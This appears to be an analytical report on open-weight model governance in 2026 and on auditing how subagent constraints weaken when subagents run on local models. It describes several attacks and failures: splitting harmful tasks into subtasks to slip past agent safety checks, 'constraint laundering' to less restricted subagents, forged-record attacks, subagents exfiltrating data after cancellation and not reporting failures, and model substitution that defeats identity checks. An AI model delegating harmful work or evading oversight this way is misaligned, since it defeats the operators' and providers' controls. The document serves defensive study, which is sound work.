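On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* about seven hours after Anthropic received the order.

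Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers that Saturday. It published the weights under the permissive MIT licence on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). A week later, the model was winning praise in Silicon Valley while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's models (Axios, 2026, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

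CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model became publicly available to download. If the assessment had found an urgent danger, Z.ai could have stopped selling hosted access, Hugging Face could have removed the model's page, and governments could have banned its use, but none of them could have deleted the copies already on private disks.

The two cases also differ because GLM-5.2 was less capable than Anthropic's newest models, so leaving it in circulation was less risky than leaving those models unprotected would have been. A fast withdrawal can also be a mistake. Anthropic said the government was worried about a jailbreak, and that a demonstration of the technique had found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic was the company under the order, and the government did not publish its own account. Access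 to Anthropic's models returned on 1 July.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Before release, a developer can test a model, strengthen its refusals or decide to keep the weights private. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also sold hosted access. Accounts differ on whether the weights came out on 25 or 28 August.

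Cornelißen says outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. The model card gives no results from the safety review. The safeguards also performed poorly when Fasano and colleagues later tested them.

The delay gave defenders some time. AISI regards the lag between hosted and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best hosted models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Two extra weeks lengthen a lag of four to seven months by roughly 7% to 12%. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. But users are protected only after maintainers fix a flaw and users install the fix, which often takes longer than two weeks.

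*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A developer can keep requiring registration for as long as it hosts a model, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended when it released its model, and the company acknowledged that it could not then control how people used or modified it.

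Delaying one developer's release also achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

### China's proposals for tiered release

A state could make such delays compulsory. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a scheme that the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed in May at a discussion convened by China's Supreme People's Court:

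- developers of basic, general-purpose models would file information with a regulator;
- frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls;
- developers would keep models that bear on national security closed, or open them only in a limited, strictly controlled way.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of any weights that could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, that ban would have prevented the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

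These ideas aren't law, but by late July the state broadcaster was explaining them to the public through a commentary account. The Ministry of Commerce has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Yet China's government has strong reasons to keep weights open, because its agencies, banks and military can run the models offline on confidential data, and no foreign company can cut them off. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that state support had contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue.

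A tiered system would apply only to future releases. It could still affect the second operator within a year or two, because anyone who wanted a stronger local model would have fewer to choose from.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on developers, including foreign developers that make a model available in the EU. Developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also document the model and inform companies that build on it, unless they release the weights under a free and open-source licence.

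The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model. A recall of published weights could stop further official distribution but couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

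Someone who modifies a model can become the developer of the modified version. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing power used in the original training. Fine-tuning a model on old build logs would use a tiny fraction of that.

The EU AI Act bans organisations from using AI for a few practices, such as social scoring. Most of their other duties, including human oversight and keeping logs, concern high-risk uses such as choosing job applicants, and don't apply yet. A subagent that reads build logs would not normally count as high-risk, and a person who runs a model for private, non-professional purposes isn't a "deployer" under the Act.

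### What model licences forbid

Some licences restrict use, but the newest restrictions mainly concern companies that host models for others. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, report that Kimi K3's licence requires a commercial agreement from companies that sell fine-tuning or access to the model. MiniMax M3's licence requires such an agreement above a revenue threshold and also prohibits certain uses. Google and Meta have instead adopted Apache 2.0, a standard licence with no list of forbidden uses.

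GLM-5.3's licence follows the MIT text except for one condition. A company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it sells access to models or fine-tuning and if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months. Z.ai decides, within reason, what the review covers. The condition exempts companies that build the model into a finished product or only relay requests to another host. It would almost never apply to a person running a local subagent.

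There appears to be no reported court judgment against anyone for breaking a use restriction in an open-weight licence. To enforce one, a developer would first have to learn of the breach. It might then have to argue that copyright protects weights, which courts have not settled. Licences probably influence large companies, whose lawyers read them, much more than they influence an operator who is already ignoring the rules.

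### US rules on models, chips and remote computing

The June order was most likely based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This law lets the Commerce Department notify a company by private letter that a particular activity needs an export licence. The department has often used such letters for chips bound for China, but an order this broad was unprecedented.

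The same method doesn't work on published weights, because no company controls access to them. Cheung and Wang say that the US government has no legal tool for regulating them. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published ones. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the voluntary US review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models from American companies.

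New restrictions could also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The United States has used chips more than any other chokepoint. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a Commerce Department rule announced on 16 November restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as closing a gap in the earlier controls.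 ABC News (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the new rules restrict remote access to advanced chips and servers.

Such rules may slow the training of future open-weight models in China, but they do little to restrain an operator who already has the weights and a graphics card.

Ordinary criminal law applies to an uncooperative operator whichever model is involved, but it is slow. Uren reports that in July 2026 a British court sentenced two hackers to five and a half years in prison each for breaking into the network of London's transport authority in 2024.

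### The debate over open release

AISI says that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later if they turn out to be harmless, but it can't take them back once they are public. When the danger is uncertain, that is a good reason to wait, especially if the model can do something no public model can. It is a poor reason to withhold a small model like the team's log reader, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could already download a better one.

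Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells hosted models, so it would benefit from restrictions on open ones. According to Uren, a source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

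Cornelißen thinks GLM-5.3 helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford the hardware could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. That is a fair point about cost, but a hosted model comes with screening, logs and the risk of a ban, which an attacker might pay a good deal to avoid.

Defenders sometimes need to avoid that screening too. When Hugging Face investigated its intrusion, the hosted models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim submitting attack commands from an attacker. Using GLM-5.2, Hugging Face finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and kept its sensitive data in-house. Providers could reduce this problem by vetting security teams in advance, but many organisations won't have registered before they are attacked. Open weights also help safety researchers. AISI says some research, including part of its own work on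 model transparency, requires access to a model's weights.

The danger of concentrated control may be the strongest argument for open weights. After the June order, Z.ai said that frontier AI "should not belong to only a few people". *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% that Monday, so the company had a commercial reason to make this argument. The order still supports it, because one unpublished letter cut off every customer of two models in an evening. Anthropic objected to the order but still thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. Once weights are public, such a process could block future downloads and hosted access but couldn't remove existing copies.

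Delaying the release of the most capable hacking models' weights by several months would preserve most of the benefits of openness, because the weights would still come out, and would give maintainers time to fix the flaws the models find. Two weeks was probably too short for that. A longer delay would need agreement among the leading developers, or a law that binds them all, since any one of them could make it pointless by publishing first.

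## Working out how much constraint inheritance is weakened

Suppose a provider requires every subagent to obey the limits on its parent. While both agents run on its servers, the provider can watch both. When the subagent runs on the customer's own machine, some of those limits hold as before and others have nobody left to enforce them. To find out how much is lost, an auditor has to take the limits one at a time:

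1. Write each constraint as a single act that the subagent must or must not perform. "Handle customer data responsibly" is too vague to check, but "put no customer names in the answer" is not.
2. Sort the constraints into four classes: access and action, content (what the subagent may say or help with), reporting and record-keeping, and stopping.
3. For each placement, name whoever or whatever would enforce the constraint if the model didn't comply. The model's training and the wording of its prompt don't count.
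4. Mark the constraint as enforced if this works every time, partly enforced if it works only sometimes or late, and otherwise unenforced.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, suggests where to look in step 3. A check belongs as close to the action as possible, at the deepest layer with enough information for it. If the subagent's layer lacks that information, the check has to happen in the parent's layer before the parent hands over the task.

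| Class | Enforcers with a hosted parent and local subagent | Enforcers with both local |
|---|---|---|
| Access and action | Operating system, network, credential issuer | The same |
| Content | The provider, for the task and the returned answer; the operator's filter, if there is one | The operator's filter, if there is one |
| Reporting and records | The provider, for the parent's side; the operator, for the rest | The operator |
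| Stopping | The provider, for the parent; the operator, for both | The operator |

### What each class loses

Access limits can stay almost fully in force because the provider enforced few of them. Anthropic, for example, doesn't know which directory the log reader may open. Moving the model to the team's graphics card changes little if its tools still have to go through the operating system, the proxy and the broker.

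When a subagent runs on a local open-weight model, limits on the content it produces go largely unenforced. The model needs only its weights to write attack code or explain how to make a poison, so firewalls and credential checks don't apply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated networks with "no usage policy to negotiate".

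The provider of a hosted parent still sees the task and the answer, but the task may be a harmless-looking fragment. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Attacks on one agent succeeded 27.9% of the time when it received the original instruction and 79.1% when it received a sequence of subtasks. The agents seemed to judge a task mainly when they first saw it and rarely reconsidered. The parent and its provider therefore have the best chance of recognising a harmful goal, because they see the whole request before the parent divides it up. If the parent also runs locally, no provider sees the request.

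Record-keeping duties stay in force if ordinary code keeps the records and the agent can't alter them. Default setups may not meet both conditions. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) found that OpenClaw keeps its audit log in a folder where a compromised agent can overwrite or delete entries.

Duties to report are harder to rebuild, because the model has to mention what happened. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a subagent that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site doesn't allow robots. The subagent didn't tell its parent, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A subagent could just as easily fail to mention that the broker refused it access to a file. The team can learn about that refusal from the broker's log, but no log will show that the subagent misread an error message.

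A duty to stop works only if the subagent is connected to its parent's status. Without that connection, a local subagent that is already working carries on after a provider suspends its parent. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested subagents that tried to send data after the user had cancelled the job. A fixed list of permitted destinations let all five attempts through, because the destinations were still on the list. Their monitor blocked all five, because cancelling the parent's permission also cancelled the subagent's.

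### An audit of twelve constraints

The example audit below applies the method to the team's log reader. Another auditor might choose different constraints or mark some of these differently. In all three cases, the parent runs on a hosted model whose provider keeps its usual logs. In the first two, the subagent has the coding agent's account and a shell, with no outer controls, so these cases differ only in where the subagent's model runs. In the third, the team has installed the container, proxy, broker, content filter, protected logs and shutdown procedure.

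| Constraint | Class | Hosted subagent | Local, no outer controls | Local, all outer controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only the log directory | Access | Unenforced | Unenforced | Enforced |
| 2. Contact no outside server | Access | Unenforced | Unenforced | Enforced |
| 3. Push nothing to the repository | Access | Unenforced | Unenforced | Enforced |
| 4. Stay out of the customer database | Access | Unenforced | Unenforced | Enforced |
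| 5. Write no attack code to disk | Content | Partly | Unenforced | Partly |
| 6. Put no weapons advice in the answer | Content | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Put no customer names in the answer | Content | Unenforced | Unenforced | Partly |
| 8. Keep a record of every prompt and output | Reporting | Enforced | Partly | Enforced |
| 9. Let an outside party see every command | Reporting | Enforced | Unenforced | Unenforced |
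| 10. Tell the parent about every failed step | Reporting | Unenforced | Unenforced | Partly |
| 11. End when the team orders it | Stopping | Partly | Partly | Enforced |
| 12. End when the provider withdraws access | Stopping | Enforced | Unenforced | Partly |

The hosted subagent has three constraints enforced, three partly enforced and six unenforced. Without outer controls, the local subagent has none enforced, three partly enforced and nine unenforced. With all the outer controls, it has six enforced, five partly enforced and one unenforced.

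Constraint 6 is marked as partly enforced even without outer controls because the provider can screen the subagent's answer when it reaches the parent. Constraint 9 remains unenforced in the last column because nobody outside the team sees its logs, even if they are complete. Constraint 12 is partly enforced in that column because a time limit stops the log reader after one hour, whatever the provider has decided.

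The local subagent does better in the last column than the hosted one does in the first, but only because the team has put outer controls around the local subagent alone. If the hosted subagent's tools ran behind the same controls, eight constraints would be enforced and four partly enforced, so the fair comparison is eight enforced for the hosted subagent against six for the local one. The two constraints that make the difference are the outside view of each command and the provider's power to end the work.

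These counts don't measure risk. Constraints 5 and 6 are marked "partly" enforced for both kinds of subagent, even though the local one has only a small filter, which the team can switch off, in place of a provider's classifiers and staff. The auditor could also split constraint 1 into ten constraints, one per folder, and add nine "enforced" marks without making anyone safer. The marks aren't independent either, because someone who gained administrator rights could remove most of the outer controls at once. To estimate risk, the team would need to know how often the subagent would break each constraint if nothing stopped it, and how much damage that would cause.

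### Whether the subagent's values matter

Muruaga argues that the damage from planted instructions depends on what the agent is authorised to do as well as on whether the model resists them. Taken further, this suggests that a subagent's values hardly matter if authorisation happens outside the model. For example, a hostile subagent that reads logs has few ways to cause harm if it can read only one folder and has no network access.

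The best objection is that a subagent can do harm within its permissions. Muruaga calls this limit the "alignment boundary". The system controls which actions an agent may take, and in which combinations, but not whether a permitted action is the right one. For example, the log reader may report why a test failed, and it could blame a security check, which the parent might then remove.

The parent can check the subagent's log, and a person reviews the change before merging it. These safeguards are convincing when the answer is easy to check and the next step is reversible. They don't help with content limits, because anyone who reads the answer has already seen any harmful advice in it. The subagent's values therefore matter little for limits on access, but they matter a good deal when people use its words directly.

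### Whether content limits need a trained parent

A second view is that only a parent agent trained to pass constraints on can cover content limits. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show what an external system can and can't do. They describe "constraint drift", in which a rule loses force as agents summarise and delegate. For example, an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder might become "clean up irrelevant files".

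Li and colleagues would give each agent a signed record containing the rule's scope, expiry time and a test, instead of reminding the agent of the rule. A program would apply the test before every critical action. That can work for "do not delete tests", because a program can recognise a deletion. A reliable test for "do not help an attacker" is much harder to write, because an explanation of a flaw can help both an attacker and the person fixing it. Besanson's design also depends on tests. It allowed no violations of its strictest rules in a simulated purchasing task, but the simulation supplied an exact test for each rule.

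A trained parent might recognise the harmful purpose that such a test misses. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then as a parent with a subagent. In most of the parent-subagent tests, the same model filled both roles. The parent's instructions pressured it to complete the task. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed ten tasks. As a parent whose subagent had no tools, it refused 35 outright, and the pair fully completed only two.

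The best objection comes from the same experiments. When the subagent had tools, the Claude parent refused only 16 tasks. It delegated cleaned-up versions of the other 33, and the subagent refused 32 of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the subagent's refusals, not the parent's selectiveness, kept the harm near zero. They report no test of the Claude parent with a more compliant subagent, but a local model that seldom refuses would probably have carried out more of those tasks. A model's role also matters, since GPT-5 fully completed 11 tasks alone but 30 as the subagent of a more permissive parent. In the tests without tools, GPT-5 as a parent passed on the harmful purpose intact in only one task, yet its subagent fully carried out 18, so removing the harmful purpose from the wording evidently didn't make the work harmless.

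Extra instructions were unreliable:

| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.2: harmful tasks fully completed | GPT-5: harmful tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 of 49 | 18 of 49 |
| Safety prompt for the subagent | 33 of 49 | 19 of 49 |
| Warning that the parent will answer for its subagent's actions | 11 of 49 | 26 of 49 |

All the models ran on hosted services and another model judged the results, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. The warning had opposite effects on the two models, and these effects are large enough to take seriously. They are a reason not to use any single prompt as a general remedy.

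Defenders of this position can reply that developers could train parents to refuse a harmful goal outright instead of passing an edited version to subagents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also proposes that subagents challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person, even when it triggers no safety filter. Better training would help, and the parent is the right place to start because it receives the whole goal. But the parent is not the only safeguard, since a content filter or a hosted subagent can also stop some harmful requests. The training also offers no assurance once an operator replaces the parent with a local model, because the operator can change that model's weights.

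### Whether the weakest subagent sets the limit

The third position is that a scheme is only as strong as its least constrained permitted subagent. Besanson calls the underlying problem "constraint laundering": an agent that may not do something passes the work to one that may. If *m*(*c*, *i*) is the mark for constraint *c* on subagent *i*, the scheme's mark for that constraint is:

*m*(*c*) = the lowest *m*(*c*, *i*) among all the subagents the parent can start

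Suppose the team's approved log reader can't reach the network, but the coding agent can also start an unrestricted model from its shell. Constraint 2 then counts as "unenforced" under the scheme, however good the log reader's container is.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested a related claim about errors. The researchers planted forged records among genuine ones and asked agents questions that the genuine records answered. The forgeries contained clues that they were fake, such as a date earlier than that of the record they supposedly corrected. When Claude Opus 4.6 delegated the reading to another copy of itself, it adopted the false answer in 4 of 180 cases. When it delegated to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model small enough for the team's card, it did so in 148 of 180. This measures how often false evidence misleads a system, not how often a model refuses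 or breaks a rule.

The title arguably overstates the result, because a strong parent can correct a weak subagent. In a test with Claude Code, the weaker model adopted the forgery in 136 of 180 cases when it worked alone, but the combined system did so in only 75. The attack failed in a code repository, where checking the original took a single search. The least constrained subagent may also have too little access to do harm.

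The weakest subagent determines what the scheme can guarantee, while a typical result also depends on the parent and how easily it can check the subagents' work. Anyone judging a guarantee should identify the weakest subagent separately for each constraint. For example, a subagent with no content filter and no network access can be the weakest on content constraints and among the strongest on access constraints.

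### Refusing delegation to unapproved models

A team can limit the loss by refusing delegation to any model it hasn't approved. OpenClaw already has a list of permitted models for each agent and supports local models through Ollama. Preventing agents from starting unapproved models through the shell also requires the limits on accounts, hardware and networks. Each new model or update has to wait for approval, and some useful models will never get it.

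An outside service applying such a list would need evidence of which model is running. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes a test in which an agent's approved model was secretly replaced with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without a check, nothing stopped the replacement in any trial, because the new model did the work. Comparing the running model with the approved one stopped the replacement every time. However, the released version of the software relies on a report from the calling agent's own machine, so a dishonest operator could defeat the check. *VET Your Agent* (2025) finds that several industry schemes, including Google's, also assume an honest host. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

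Hardware attestation would provide better evidence, but the team's consumer card probably doesn't support it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a substitute in which an auditor runs the declared model again on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs. Open weights make this easier because the auditor can download the same files. The method still requires accurate records and settings that give repeatable output, and it would roughly double the computation for every job the auditor checks.

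Recent proposals on agent identity only partly cover self-hosted models. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), which extends a common login standard, defines an "agent provider" as the organisation that creates, trains, deploys or hosts an agent. With downloaded weights, these may be different organisations, so a service can't tell from the provider's name who can stop the agent.

The IETF, which develops internet standards, expanded its work on agents in 2026. According to the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), several dozen drafts now address some part of agent identity or delegation, but no standard defines a permanent, portable record of who delegated what. Four of the drafts bear on the team's case:

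- McGuinness (2026) proposes attested statements about an agent's platform, model and runtime environment. The draft covers agents that start subagents and has a section on local ones, so it comes closest to the team's set-up.
- Hassan (2026), in *Agent Delegation Profile*, sets rules for narrowing authority at every step, which a service can check offline.
- Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, would use attestation as evidence of where an audit record came from.
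- Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, whose authors include people from OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, apply existing standards instead of defining new ones.

Ibrahim and Li would also let a delegation carry a condition such as "valid only on secure hardware". All these proposals could strengthen access limits and records, but they can't do much for content limits, because a local model needs no token to write text that stays on the machine.

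### Returning sensitive subtasks to a hosted model

The parent agent weakens content limits least if it sends sensitive subtasks to a hosted model and the rest to the local one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving a less trusted agent tasks that need little background information, produce results that are easy to check and have reversible effects. Finding the first error in a build log meets all three conditions, but working out whether an attacker could exploit that error does not, so the team would keep that task on the hosted model.

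This arrangement gives up some of the privacy that made local models attractive, and the team pays for each hosted request. Protected hardware could reduce this loss of privacy, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a service that runs its models on such hardware. The hosted model may also refuse legitimate security work, as hosted models did when Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its own systems. Someone also has to decide which tasks are sensitive, and if the parent agent decides, it may mistake a sensitive task for a harmless one and send it to the local model.

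The safeguard against errors that adds the least overhead is to have the parent check the original evidence. In a test by Wang and Mannby, the combined system adopted a forgery in 15 of 40 cases. Requiring the subagent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and telling the parent to read the record reduced it to none. The log reader could return the file name, the line numbers and the few lines that support its diagnosis. The parent would then open that part of the log before changing any code. This would use a few hundred extra tokens and send those lines to Anthropic.
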